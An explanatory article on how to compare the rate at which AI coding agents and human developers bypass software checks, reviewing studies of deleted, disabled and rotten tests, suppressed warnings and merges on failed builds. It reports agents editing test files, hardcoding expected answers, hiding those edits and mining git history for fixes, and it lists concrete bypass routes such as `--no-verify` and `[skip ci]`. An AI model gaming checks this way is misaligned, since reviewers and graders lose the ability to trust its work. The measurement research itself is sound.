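# Do AI coding agents bypass checks more often than human developers? How to measure a human baseline

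## What would it mean for agents to bypass checks more often than developers?

A *check* is any rule or mechanism that a change to a software project's code has to satisfy: a test, a warning from a compiler or a linter (a program that scans source code for likely mistakes), a required build, a colleague's review, or a written instruction such as a ban on editing the test files. A *bypass* gets a change past a check without satisfying what the check exists to verify, as when a developer deletes a test that keeps failing or an administrator merges a change while the build is still broken. Coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until they judge the task done, also bypass checks. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, recorded agents writing the expected answers straight into their programs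 and altering the test files that graded them. Asking whether agents do this more often than developers means comparing rates, and "more often" has at least three meanings, which can give opposite answers on the same data.

### From edit to merge

A change goes through mostly the same steps whether a person or an agent writes it. The author edits a private copy of the code and runs the tests there. The author then saves the result as a *commit*, a labelled snapshot in Git, the version-control program that most projects use. Git can run a script chosen by the project, called a pre-commit hook, before it accepts the commit, but Git's documented `--no-verify` option bypasses the hook. Next, the author opens a *pull request*, which proposes the change to the project. *Continuous integration* (CI) automatically builds and tests the proposed change, reviewers read it, and someone with the right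 permissions merges it into the main code.

Whether a failed build or a missing review stops a merge depends on the project's settings. GitHub's documentation page *About protected branches* describes the options. A project can require a certain number of approving reviews and specify which CI checks must pass. By default, though, these rules don't apply to administrators. Anyone with write access can also set the result of a status check by hand, unless the project has tied that check to a particular app. If the author pushes more code after an approval, the approval still counts and the new code can be merged without review, unless the project has turned on the setting that dismisses stale approvals.

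### Eight ways past a check

Researchers who study agents have compiled long lists of ways to bypass a test. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) gave three reviewers a rubric of thirteen signs of "test hacking", from skipped tests to production code that reuses constants found only in the tests. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) distinguishes 54 categories. Both lists cover tests thoroughly but include almost nothing on review, which is a large part of what a change must pass before it enters a real codebase. The table below covers both tests and review. It separates what remains in the repository and the platform's records from what appears only in a *trajectory*, the step-by-step record of an agent's commands, edits, outputs and sometimes reasoning.

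| Bypass | Trace in the repository or the platform's records | What only a trajectory shows |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling or deleting a failing test | The commit removes the test or adds a skip marker | That the test was failing at the time, and whether the author first tried to repair the code |
| Weakening an assertion (the line in a test that compares result and expectation) | The commit loosens the comparison or replaces the expected value | The failed run before the edit |
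| Writing code that fits only the test's inputs | Literal answers, or branches on the test's own values, in the source; a reader has to set code and test side by side to notice | The author opening the test file to copy the answers |
| Suppressing a warning | A suppression comment or a changed linter configuration | A flag that silenced the warning for one local run |
| Skipping a build | `[skip ci]` or a similar phrase in the commit message | A skipped local hook, since `--no-verify` leaves no mark on the commit |
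| Merging on a failed check | The failed result beside the merge; an entry in the platform's log of rule bypasses | Whether the agent had looked at the failure before it merged |
| Merging without review | A pull request with no approval, or with new code after the last approval | Who told the agent to merge, if anyone did |
| Ignoring a written instruction | The forbidden change, provided the instruction is also in the repository | Instructions from the conversation; forbidden steps that alter no file, such as a web search |

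Some of these traces need interpretation. According to GitHub's *Skipping workflow runs*, a check stays "pending" if the author skips it by including a skip phrase in the commit message. If the project requires that check, the pull request cannot merge until someone pushes a commit without the phrase. The phrase therefore proves that a build was skipped, but it proves a bypass only if the check was optional or somebody overrode it. GitHub keeps better records of merges. Its *Managing rulesets for a repository* describes a log that marks each action as a pass, a fail or a bypass, and *Rule insights dashboard generally available* (2026) added charts of the most active bypassers. However, the dashboard is in the repository's settings, which the project's staff can read but outside researchers usually cannot.

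Any comparison is difficult because developers leave almost none of the evidence in the right-hand column of the table. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) points out that tests judge only the final state of a repository, not how the author produced it. The paper lists seven suspect behaviours and the evidence for each. Weakened assertions and new skip markers are visible in the finished patch, but a search through the project's history for a ready-made fix appears only as commands in the trajectory. A study that counted agents' bypasses from trajectories and developers' bypasses from commits would therefore find more bypasses among the agents even if the two groups behaved identically.

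### Honest errors, permitted bypasses and reward hacking

If a developer's code is wrong and the tests happen to miss it, the change has passed the check without satisfying its purpose, but this is an honest error rather than a bypass. A bypass also requires that the author of the change altered the check, kept it from running, overrode its result, did what it forbade, or wrote code keyed to its particular cases. *FrogNano* (2026), on the training of a small coding agent, makes a similar distinction. Its detector for cheating excludes failures of capability, timeouts and badly formatted submissions, and it ignores skip markers in scratch tests that the agent wrote to reproduce a bug.

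A passing grade does not show whether an agent bypassed a check. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 runs in which agents had passed benchmark tasks. In one, the agent wrote all seven tests the task required but put them in a new file, although the grading rubric required an existing one. The grader passed the work anyway. Luo and colleagues class this pass as unearned and attribute it to a weak grader. Some of the 54 categories of Deshpande and colleagues should also be left out of a count of bypasses, because they describe bad code that may not bypass any check. For example, flooding a file with comments or choosing absurdly long variable names bypasses a check only if some check measures comments or names.

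Projects also allow some bypasses. A team may disable an unreliable test and record why, and GitHub exempts administrators by default. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced an "exempt" status for trusted, high-volume automation. These *sanctioned* bypasses complicate a comparison because people and agents have different permissions. A senior developer may be allowed to merge despite a failing build when an agent is not, or the reverse. It seems fairest to count sanctioned bypasses in both groups and report them separately from other bypasses.

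Bypassing is harder to define when the test itself is wrong. Gomez gave eight models nine programming problems whose checkers rejected valid answers or contained faulty data, and ran each model under four conditions. In 95 runs, the agent edited the test files. Independently written validators confirmed that the agent's solution was correct in 70 of those runs. In 10, the solution was wrong but passed the edited test. In the remaining 15, the solution was either wrong and did not pass or impossible to adjudicate. Gomez counts all 95 runs as reward hacking, while counting only wrong solutions that passed the edited test would give 10. Arguably, the 70 runs with correct solutions bypassed nothing, because they met the requirements the tests were meant to check. But 24 of them took place under the two conditions that included a written policy against touching the tests, so the agent got past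 a faulty test legitimately but bypassed an instruction. The agent disclosed the edit in its submitted answer in only 3 of the 95 runs. This makes the edits harder to treat as repairs, because an undisclosed repair leaves the project with a changed test and no explanation.

Researchers studying an ordinary repository have no validator and see only the edit, which favours counting acts, as Gomez does. A rule based on acts is unambiguous, and researchers can set it before seeing the data, whereas a rule based on outcomes depends on who judges them. Counting acts will include some legitimate repairs by both developers and agents, so a study has to estimate how many by reading a sample.

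*Reward hacking* is the machine-learning term closest to bypass. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines it as the discovery of "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward", and describes two overlapping kinds: in one the scoring rule is flawed, and in the other the environment leaves a gap that lets the agent avoid the challenge. Code that returns memorised test answers is both a reward hack and a bypass, but the two do not always coincide. Many of the violations that Luo and colleagues found consisted of agents looking up the reference solution in the project's Git history. This is cheating on a benchmark, which is meant to measure whether the model can find the fix, but a developer who copies an existing fix is doing normal work. A developer who merges code despite a failing build has bypassed a check, though no reward signal is involved. A benchmark's rate of reward hacking therefore cannot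 serve as an estimate of a bypass rate until someone has gone through the categories and removed what would be normal work for a person.

### Why the definition should leave out intent

One could reserve the word "bypass" for deliberate acts, much as Luo and colleagues do with "violation" in their audit. They count a pass as a violation only if the trajectory contains evidence of a mechanism, of intent, and of relevance to the grade. This suits their purpose because a benchmark with a deliberate exploit needs different repairs from one with a sloppy grader. In one case, the agent had requested the "verbatim" source of the test file it was supposed to write, and the auditors took this as a sign of deliberate use.

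No such evidence exists for developers. A commit message that reads "fix tests" is equally consistent with a repair, a bypass or a mistake. If a study required proof of intent from both groups, the developers' count would fall towards zero, and agents would look worse by comparison than they are. If it required proof only from agents, they would look better than they are. Intent is hard to judge even with full trajectories. In the audit, two authors labelled 39 sampled runs as legitimate, unearned, or unearned through reward hacking. They agreed on 31, and the same author gave the harsher label in all eight disagreements.

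The bypass rate must be based on acts that can be observed in the same way in agents and developers, so it doesn't account for intent. It counts careless and deliberate bypasses together, though the difference matters a good deal for assigning blame or choosing a remedy. Researchers can record intent separately where there is evidence of it.

### What to divide by

The *bypass rate* is the number of bypasses divided by the number of commits, pull requests, tasks, or *opportunities*, which are occasions when a check stands in the way and a bypass is possible. The choice of denominator can determine whether agents or developers have the higher rate. In an invented example, developers and agents each open 1,000 pull requests, and no pull request contains more than one bypass.

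| | Developers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pull requests that met a failing check | 200 | 500 |
| Bypasses | 20 | 30 |
| Bypasses per pull request | 2% | 3% |
| Bypasses per opportunity | 10% | 6% |

Per pull request the agents' rate is half as high again as the developers'. Per opportunity it is a little over half of theirs. Both statements are true, and a simple identity connects them:

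bypasses ÷ pull requests = (opportunities ÷ pull requests) × (bypasses ÷ opportunities)

In this example, developers bypass checks at a rate of 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 per pull request, and agents at 0.50 × 0.06 = 0.03. The agents' rate is 1.5 times as high (2.5 × 0.6) because they meet failing checks 2.5 times as often but are only 0.6 times as likely to bypass one. With the same 0.06 tendency to bypass, agents would exceed the developers' rate whenever more than a third of their pull requests met a failing check.

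The figures don't show why the agents run into more failures. The agents may write worse code. Developers may also run the tests on their own machines and open a pull request only once everything passes, so some of their failures, and perhaps some of their bypasses, would go unrecorded.

Opportunities also need a counting rule. An agent that runs a failing test, edits the code and tries again may fail the same test four times in ten minutes. If that happened on all 500 pull requests and every failure counted as an opportunity, the agents' 30 bypasses would be divided by 2,000 instead of 500. The rate would drop from 6% to 1.5% even though the number of bypasses was the same. Counting repeated failures of the same check on one pull request as one opportunity prevents this.

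Published figures for agents show that the bypass rate depends heavily on the denominator. In Gomez's runs with neither a policy nor a way to report the fault, agents hacked 23.6% of the time on the nine problems with defective checkers and almost never on nine others with sound checkers. Combining the two sets equally would give a rate of about 12% for the same models. This is a good reason to divide by opportunities, but opportunities also differ. Across the nine defective problems, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. A per-opportunity comparison is therefore fair only to the extent that agents and developers face similar failures.

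A rate can also depend on whether it counts tasks or runs. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents many hours, agents attempted at least one exploit on 15 of the 20 audited tasks (75%), although no exploit earned any reward. One run with an attempt is enough to count a task, and the paper reports its rate per run instead. The difference between the per-task and per-run rates grows with the number of runs. If an agent bypasses a check with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of at least one bypass in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so an agent that bypasses a check in 5% of runs would do so at least once on about 40% of tasks after ten runs at each.

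A denominator can even change because behaviour improved. Luo and colleagues computed their rates over tasks that a model had passed. A model that stops exploiting a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the count. On the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Fable 5 had violations on 36 of the 49 tasks it passed (73%), and its successor Fable 5.1 on 4 of 36 (11%). On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 (67%). The smaller denominator accounts for about 7 points of the 62-point fall. Differences in the test setup, which the researchers did not equalise, may explain some of the rest.

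### Three claims under one sentence

Multiplying the rate per pull request by the number of pull requests gives the total:

bypasses = pull requests × (opportunities ÷ pull requests) × (bypasses ÷ opportunities)

People who assert that agents bypass checks more often may have in mind the last factor, the last two, or the whole product.

The last factor is disposition, the claim that an agent is more likely than a developer to bypass a check that blocks its work. To test this, an experiment can give people and agents the same failing checks on the same tasks, with the same instructions and permissions, and compare the share of failing checks that each group bypasses. Repository data rarely allows this comparison, because agents and developers seldom encounter the same failure. In the invented example, the claim is false.

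Someone who manages a project may care more about how often agents' pull requests contain bypasses. If an agent's pull request is more likely to contain one than a developer's, reviewers should read it more closely, whether the cause is a readiness to cut corners or a habit of writing code that fails its tests. The right measure here is bypasses per pull request in everyday use, preferably compared within the same repository so that differences between projects aren't mistaken for differences between agents and developers. Agents run into failing checks more often, and this measure should include that effect, because adjusting for it would measure disposition instead. In the example, agents do bypass checks more often by this measure, at 3% against 2% for developers.

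The whole product is the total number of bypasses, and the claim about it is that agents add more because they produce more code. If the agents in the example opened 5,000 pull requests at the same rates, they would add 150 bypasses to the developers' 20. If they opened 400, they would add 12, and the claim would be false even though their rates had not changed. Testing this claim requires a count over a fixed period that covers all the work of both groups, assigns each bypass to its author, and separates merged changes from those that reviewers rejected. When a person merges an agent's pull request despite a failing build, the agent wrote the code but the person overrode the check, so the study has to decide beforehand which of them the bypass is assigned to.

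## How often do developers disable, delete or skip tests?

In the two largest studies of the question, developers disabled tests in 0.8% of their commits and deleted tests in 0.5%. Both acts change the project's files, so researchers can still count them years later. But they can't as easily tell how many of these changes bypassed a check, because developers also disable tests for unfinished code and delete tests for code they have removed.

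### Disabled tests

Kim, Yang and colleagues searched the histories of 15 large open-source Java systems, including Hadoop, Kafka and Cassandra, for changes that disabled tests (*How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, 2021). The histories contain about 122,000 commits from January 2015 to January 2020.

In Java, a test is usually a method with the label `@Test`, which tells a testing framework such as JUnit to run it. Kim and colleagues wrote a tool that recognises four ways of disabling a test: adding the label `@Ignore`, setting the test's `enabled` option to false, removing the `@Test` label, and commenting out the whole test. A method without the `@Test` label may just be a helper, so the tool counts it as a disabled test only if the same method was an active test in an earlier or later version. The tool follows tests through renames and moves by comparing each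 version with the next. It records a disabling change when a test is active before a commit and disabled after it. The researchers checked 364 of these changes by hand, and 98% were correct.

They could check only what the tool found, so the number of disabled tests it missed is unknown. The tool does not look for single assertions commented out inside a test that still runs. It can also miss disabled tests written for JUnit 3, which needs no `@Test` label, and its published rules do not include `@Disabled`, the label that replaced `@Ignore` in JUnit 5. The true number of disabled tests is probably higher than the tool's count.

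The tool found 3,111 disabling changes, or about 25 per 1,000 commits. They were concentrated in 949 commits, or 8 per 1,000. Kim and colleagues compared disabling with routine tidying of test code, such as renaming a test. Disabling was 19% more common than tidying by number of changes, but 29% less common by number of commits containing such changes.

Both figures are calculated over all commits, including those where no test failed, so they don't measure how often developers disable a test when it fails. For example, a rate of 25 per 1,000 commits could occur if developers met one failing test in every 20 commits and disabled half of those tests, or if they met one in every two commits and disabled a twentieth of them.

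It is also not a rate of misconduct. Two of the researchers read the commit messages, code comments and bug reports for a sample of disabled tests and sorted the tests by reason. Their published breakdown covers 327 tests.

| Why developers disabled the test | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It failed, and they were still working on the bug | 81 | 25% |
| It was flaky, passing and failing at random | 42 | 13% |
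| It failed and they did not plan a fix, it was too slow, or the build system could not run it | 10 | 3% |
| They were building, retiring or restructuring a feature | 78 | 24% |
| They meant to run it by hand, mostly because it needed manual set-up or was expensive | 38 | 12% |
| An outside library had a fault or lacked a function | 21 | 6% |
| It duplicated another test, or a class had inherited it needlessly | 16 | 5% |
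| It was obsolete, or they disabled it by mistake | 9 | 3% |
| No reason found | 32 | 10% |

About 42% of the changes in the sample have a reason that doesn't depend on a failure, such as an unfinished feature or a test that someone has to run by hand. Flaky tests are typical sanctioned bypasses, and adding them brings the share that looks sanctioned to 55%. Another 28% are tests that developers disabled because of a failure or a similar obstacle other than flakiness. If the sample is typical of all 3,111 changes, between 7 and 15 changes per 1,000 commits might be unsanctioned bypasses. The upper figure includes the flaky tests, trouble with outside libraries, mistakes and unexplained cases. Even the lower figure includes some permitted bypasses, because some developers filed a bug report to remind themselves to turn the test back on.

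Many developers still forgot about the tests they had disabled. Kim and colleagues followed 3,017 disabled tests until the study period ended in January 2020. Developers re-enabled 30% of them and deleted 28%, and 41% were still disabled at the end. Developers took a median of 39 days to re-enable a test and 92 days to delete one. Those remaining tests had been disabled for a median of more than two years. A few of them may have been re-enabled later. But in the sample, developers had already fixed the underlying issue for 68% of the tests that stayed disabled, so temporary bypasses often became permanent through neglect. Counting the disabled tests in a project today would therefore mostly measure how well its developers clean up, and only partly how often they disable tests.

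### Deleted tests

*Understanding Test Deletion in Java Applications* (Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha, 2025) looked for deleted tests in 449,592 commits from seven Java projects. Scripts found 32,871 tests that were present before a commit and absent after it. An automatic tool identified 5,230 of these as only moved, renamed or otherwise restructured, and two of the researchers found another 3,210 by reading the rest over about six weeks. That left 24,431 real deletions. Without this filtering, the count would have been about a third too high. A comparison of agents' deletions with people's would have to filter both groups in the same way, since one may reorganise its tests more than the other.

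Deleted tests are even more clustered than disabled ones. There were 54 deleted tests per 1,000 commits, but only 5 commits per 1,000 deleted any. Most of those commits removed one or two tests, while a single one removed 3,100. The share of commits that delete tests also varies between projects, from 3 per 1,000 in the charting library JFreeChart to 33 per 1,000 in the mathematics library Commons Math. Google's Compatibility Test Suite for Android supplied 89% of all the commits, and leaving it out triples the rate to 15 per 1,000. Variation this large is a strong reason to compare agents and developers within the same project.

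Bhatta and colleagues examined the reasons for the 7,326 deletions outside the Android suite. They classed 6,694 of the tests (91.4%) as obsolete, because the code they tested no longer existed or the test no longer compiled. They classed another 518 (7%), which still passed, as redundant. The remaining 114 (1.6%) failed, but all were placeholders in the date library Joda-Time that developers had written to fail and mostly deleted within four days. By this classification, the developers of six projects with histories of 14 to 20 years deleted no failing tests except these placeholders.

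The method partly explains why the record looks so clean. The researchers checked whether a deleted test had been failing by running it on the version of the project just before the deletion. Suppose a developer rewrites a function, sees a test fail, and deletes the test in the same commit as the rewrite. The test still passes on the version before that commit, so the researchers would count it as redundant. Any bypasses of this kind are among the 518.

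Some of those 518 deletions look doubtful. In 103 of them, removing the test reduced the share of the project's code that its tests execute, and the commit added no new tests to compensate. All but two of the 103 came from one project, the code analyser PMD. If all 518 were bypasses, they would account for 7% of the deletions and occur in about 2 commits per 1,000. If only the 103 were, they would account for 1.4% of the deletions. The "obsolete" group may include a few more bypasses, because a test counted as obsolete if any method it called had been removed, even if the developer could have updated the test instead. Still, counting every deletion as a bypass would probably overstate the number of bypasses by a factor of ten or more.

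Pinto, Sinha and Orso (2012), in *Understanding Myths and Realities of Test-Suite Evolution*, took successive releases of the same six programs, dating from 2002 to 2012, and tested in the opposite direction, running the old release's tests on the new release's code. This avoids the problem of tests that break and disappear in the same commit. Of the tests that failed, developers had repaired 1,121 and deleted 1,594.

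Developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, but 93% of the deleted tests failed because they no longer compiled, which usually means the code they called had been removed. Only 112 could still run. Pinto and colleagues read 30 of these and judged every one obsolete. One JFreeChart test, for example, required the program to treat years before 1900 as invalid, but the new release accepted them. Finding no exceptions in a sample of 30 is still consistent with an exception rate of about one in ten, so perhaps as many as 11 of the 112 were deleted for convenience, compared with 1,121 tests that were repaired.

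Of the studies of project histories here, the one by Pinto and colleagues comes closest to a rate per opportunity, because its denominator is the number of failing tests. But it compares releases that are often months apart, so it misses tests that developers disabled and restored in between. When Pinto and colleagues compared versions of PMD that were only weeks apart, the share of repairs among all test changes rose from 9% to 20%. They also counted some moved tests as deleted. They reported 400 deletions in Gson, a data-conversion library, up to 2011, while Bhatta and colleagues found 260 over a longer period.

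### Tests that pass without checking anything

A test can also stay in place and pass without running its assertions. Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2019) called these *Rotten Green Tests* (green usually means a pass) and found 294 among 19,905 tests (1.5%) in mature projects written in the Pharo language. *RTj* (Martinez, Etien and colleagues, 2019) found 427 such tests in 26 of 67 popular Java projects. One of them, from Alibaba's Sentinel library, goes through a list to check each item, but the list is always empty.

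Most of these cases are probably honest errors. Martinez and colleagues think it very likely that the developers did not know their assertions never ran. Some cases are not errors. For example, a test in the Streamex library has one set of assertions for Java 9 and another for other versions, so only one set can run at a time. These figures describe the tests at one moment, so nobody can calculate a rate of bypasses per commit from them.

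In 48 of the 427 Java cases, the test returned before it reached its assertions. A developer or an agent could add such a return deliberately to disable a failing test. Kim and colleagues' tool for counting disabled tests would miss it because the test keeps its label, and Bhatta and colleagues' count of deleted tests would miss it because the test still exists.

### What happens before the commit

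Much of what developers do about a failing test happens before they commit anything. Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2015) observed this stage directly in *When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs*. They recruited 416 software engineers to install WatchDog, an extension for the code editor Eclipse that records when its user reads code, types or runs a test. It collected 24,255 hours of work between November 2014 and March 2015.

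In projects with tests that they could run from the editor, the engineers ran none in 85% of sessions (2,897 of 3,424). In the other sessions they ran tests about 21 times on average. The engineers were volunteers who probably cared more about testing than most developers, and they knew that someone was watching, so most developers may test even less. Not running tests in the editor isn't a bypass if a server runs them later, as some developers of Eclipse itself arrange.

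Of the engineers' 10,840 test runs, 65% failed, counting those in which the code did not compile. The engineers' first reaction was to read the production code in over 60% of cases and to turn to the test in 17%. The 7,047 failed runs came from 2,936 distinct tests, and WatchDog later recorded a pass for 70% of those tests. Half of the repairs took less than 10 minutes, and three quarters took less than 25.

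Few of these quickly repaired failures would appear in a repository, whereas agents' trajectories record every failed run. If researchers divide developers' bypasses by the failures that reached the server, but divide agents' bypasses by all the failures in their trajectories, they leave out most of the occasions on which developers simply fixed the code, and the developers' rate per opportunity will be too high. *T-Evos*, a study of test failures that reached CI, found that developers resolve most of them within a day, though some take weeks.

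WatchDog never recorded a pass for the remaining 30% of the failing tests. The engineers may have renamed a test, run it outside the editor or fixed it after the study ended, so this figure is not an estimate of how many they gave up on. The recordings also contain a few skips that no repository would show. In 240 cases an engineer ran a smaller selection of tests than the time before, usually to look at one test in isolation. In 9% of these cases, the engineer left out a few troublesome tests and ran the rest.

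Asking developers would probably not fill these gaps, because they are unlikely to report accurately how often they skip a test when they misjudge how much they test at all. The engineers in the study estimated that they spent 48% of their time on tests, but the recordings showed 25%. Users of 93 projects said that they practised test-driven development, in which the developer writes a failing test before the code, but WatchDog found any sign of it in only 12.

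### Other languages and newer data

Nearly all of these numbers come from Java. *PyNose* (2021) measured how common various signs of poor test design are in open-source Python projects, not how often developers introduce them. Nobody seems to have published a count like Kim and colleagues' for Python or JavaScript.

The Java rate may not apply to Python, because Python developers have ready-made ways to skip tests for ordinary reasons. *How to use skip and xfail to deal with tests*, a documentation page for the Python testing framework pytest, describes a marker that skips a test only under a stated condition, such as running on Windows. Developers need such conditions because operating systems differ, for example in how they write file paths, as *How and Why Developers Implement OS-Specific Tests* (2025) explains. *Unit Testing, Model Validation, and Biological Simulation* (2015) describes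 how OpenWorm, a biological simulation project, writes tests for scientific data before anyone has entered the data, and skips them until the data arrive. A researcher who counted new skip markers in Python would have to read each one's condition and reason before calling it a bypass.

Before about 2023, coding agents wrote practically none of the code in these repositories, so researchers can attribute the commits to people without having to identify who wrote each one. Nearly all the human figures here come from that period, including those in the 2025 study of deletions, whose project histories appear to end around 2022 or 2023. But comparing these figures with agents working in 2026 would mix the difference between people and agents with any changes in testing tools and habits since then.

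The last column of the table below is a judgement based on the reasons researchers recorded, because none of the studies checked the changes against the projects' own rules. The table includes changes that bypassed nothing, such as deleting an obsolete test.

| Study | Period | Language | Numerator | Denominator | Rate | Share that looks sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 2015–2020 | Java | 3,111 disabling changes, in 949 commits | About 122,000 commits | 25 changes, or 8 commits, per 1,000 | 42% to 55% |
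| Bhatta and colleagues | About 2002–2023 | Java | 24,431 deleted tests, in 2,125 commits | 449,592 commits | 54 tests, or 5 commits, per 1,000 | About 93%, in the six projects with known reasons |
| Pinto and colleagues | 2002–2012 | Java | 1,594 failing tests deleted | 2,715 failing tests deleted or repaired | 59% | Nearly all |
| *Rotten Green Tests* | Published 2019 | Pharo | 294 tests with assertions that never run | 19,905 tests | 1.5% | Does not apply; probably mostly errors |
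| Martinez and colleagues | Published 2019 | Java | 26 projects with such tests | 67 projects | 39% | Does not apply; probably mostly errors |
| Beller and colleagues | 2014–2015 | Java | 2,897 sessions without a test run | 3,424 sessions in which one was possible | 85% | Unknown; a server may have run the tests later |
| Beller and colleagues | 2014–2015 | Java | 885 failing tests with no later pass on record | 2,936 failing tests | 30% | Unknown |

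## How often do developers override warnings, builds and review?

In GitHub projects from 2014 and earlier, developers merged some pull requests that had failed an automated build, and in more than a third of those cases they hadn't fixed the failure first. For warnings, coverage and review, researchers have mostly counted overrides but not the opportunities to override, so they can rarely calculate a rate.

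### Suppressed warnings

Developers can suppress a warning from a linter or another static analyser (a tool that checks code without running it) with a marker in the code or a rule in a separate filter file. Many teams allow this, and a suppression that a person reviews is a sanctioned bypass. In *Suppressions of Suppressions*, Abramov (2025) is happy for linter errors to fail a build, because a developer who is sure of the code can suppress the warning and have a person review the suppression.

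Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023), in *Quieting the Static*, searched 1,425 Java projects that used the analyser FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs. They found suppressions in the filter files of 168 projects and in the code of 91. These counts include 20 projects that had both, so about 17% of the projects had suppressions. Two of the researchers then read a sample of each kind of suppression, along with the code it applied to, and judged why the developers had suppressed the warning.

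| Reason for the suppression | Filter files (368) | Markers in code (340) |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reported a problem that wasn't there | 17 (5%) | 15 (4%) |
| The tool described the code correctly but wrongly assumed it was a problem | 148 (40%) | 115 (34%) |
| The warning concerned test code | 25 (7%) | 55 (16%) |
| The warning concerned generated files or other code outside the analysis | 77 (21%) | 39 (11%) |
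| The warning was right and easy to fix | 53 (14%) | 96 (28%) |
| The warning was right but needed a large rewrite | 48 (13%) | 20 (6%) |

Only 4% to 5% of the suppressions were for false alarms in the strict sense. Including the wrong assumptions, which a developer would probably also call false alarms, raises the share to 45% in filter files and 38% in code. The last two rows are the most likely to be unsanctioned bypasses, at 27% and 34%, though some teams may have agreed to postpone those repairs.

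*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 7,357 suppression comments in 46 popular Python projects that use the linter Pylint, or 1.1 per 1,000 lines of code. Fourteen projects had none, and one, Salt, had 3,200. In the ten projects examined closely, 50.8% of the comments no longer hid any warning. Someone may, for example, have fixed the code but left the comment. As with disabled tests, the number of suppression comments in a project today is therefore a poor guide to how often its developers add them.

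Hu and colleagues also traced when developers added each suppression. They found 2,146 additions in 9,201 commits, or 233 per 1,000 commits, about nine times the rate of disabled tests in the Java projects that Kim and colleagues studied. This is probably too high for Python projects in general, because the ten projects all had at least 30 suppressions and the count began at the first commit that contained one. The rate ranged from 13 per 1,000 commits in Buildbot to more than one per commit in Thumbor. Developers often add suppressions in batches, and a single commit in the project DVC added 55.

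The two studies differ on why developers suppress warnings. Hu and colleagues list false positives among the common reasons, while Liargkovas and colleagues found few. This is partly a matter of labeling, since one researcher may call a case a "wrong assumption" and another may call it a "false positive". The evidence also differs, as Hu and colleagues relied largely on commit messages, discussions and replies from 11 developers, and people who explain a suppression probably tend to have a good reason for it. To compare developers with agents, the same people would need to judge both groups' suppressions without knowing who wrote them.

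Neither study gives the share of warnings that professional developers suppress, because neither counted the warnings developers fixed. Hu and colleagues collected more suitable records from 46 student projects. Each team reported the warnings it started with, the ones it fixed and the ones it left, with reasons. These records include the total needed to calculate a share, but the course rewarded students for fixing every useful warning, so their rate would be a poor guide to ordinary work. The studies also leave out type checkers, such as TypeScript's, whose errors developers can silence with a similar comment.

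### Ignored coverage checks

A coverage check fails when the project's tests run too little of the code. *Running a Red Light* (Sterk, Wessel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed developers whose projects use the coverage tool Codecov. Of the 2,000 people emailed in December 2021, 278 completed the survey. More than 80% of them said they at least sometimes ignore a failing coverage check.

The survey also asked when they would do so. About 26% mentioned trivial drops in coverage, 23% more urgent priorities, 23% code that is hard to test, and 22% failures unrelated to the change. Only 9% said that better coverage wasn't worth the effort. Many of these are reasonable grounds for an exception, but the survey doesn't show whether the projects' rules allowed one.

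The 80% is the share of engineers who ignored a failing check at least once. Converting it into a share of failing checks requires knowing how many each engineer encountered. If all the engineers ignored each failing check independently with the same probability, that probability would have to be 55% with two failing checks each, 15% with ten, and 0.8% with 200. But engineers surely differ in how often they ignore checks. If four fifths of them ignored every failing check and the rest ignored none, the share of checks ignored could be 80%.

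Comparing developers and agents by whether they have *ever* ignored a check would be especially unfair to agents, because one model may do the work of thousands of developers and so encounter far more failing checks than any one person.

### Merges on a failed build

In *Initial and Eventual Software Quality Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub* (2016), Yu, Vasilescu and colleagues came much closer to measuring a rate per opportunity. They studied data up to October 2014 from projects that used Travis CI, then the most popular CI service on GitHub. For one analysis, they classified 10,932 merged pull requests from 64 projects by build result.

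| Build result | Merged pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 8,891 | 81.3% |
| Failed, and developers fixed it before the merge | 1,281 | 11.7% |
| Failed, and developers merged it without a fix | 760 | 7.0% |

Developers therefore merged 760 (37%) of the 2,041 pull requests with a failure without fixing it. The table leaves out pull requests that never reached the main code. Projects presumably rejected some of those because of the failure, so developers must have merged less than 37% of all failing pull requests unfixed. *Continuous integration in a social-coding world* (2015) reports a median success rate of 75.9% for pull requests, so about one in four failed.

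Most of these merges may have been justified. Yu and colleagues read ten of them at random and found that every failure had a cause outside the pull request, such as a bug in another module, a broken test suite or a crashed service. In one case, a team member noted that the tests had timed out on Travis but passed locally, and merged the change. Ten cases are too few to be sure, because a sample that small could contain no unjustified merges even if a quarter of all such merges were unjustified. Unjustified merges could make up anything from almost none to nearly 10% of the merged pull requests that had failed.

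Pull requests merged on a failed build were not significantly more likely than those merged on a passing build to cause a bug in the next six months. This is also weak evidence that the failures were mostly harmless, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out odds almost 60% higher.

The count misses some bypasses that projects permitted in advance. A project could configure Travis to let certain tests fail without failing the whole build, and a pull request that failed only those tests would count as passed.

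### Builds left broken

A main branch can also stay broken after a merge. *Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré, Furtado and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,270 projects with Travis data from 2012 to 2016 and found that 85% had at least one build that stayed broken for more than four days. "CI theater" is a practitioners' term for appearing to practise continuous integration without really doing so.

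As with the coverage survey, the share of projects with a build broken for at least four days largely reflects how many chances each project had. Felidré and colleagues chose the four-day threshold from their own data so that about a quarter of broken builds would last at least that long. If long breakages occurred at random, a project with seven broken builds would have an 87% chance of at least one. The average durations are more informative. Very small projects left a build broken for about 20 days on average, compared with one or two days in large projects.

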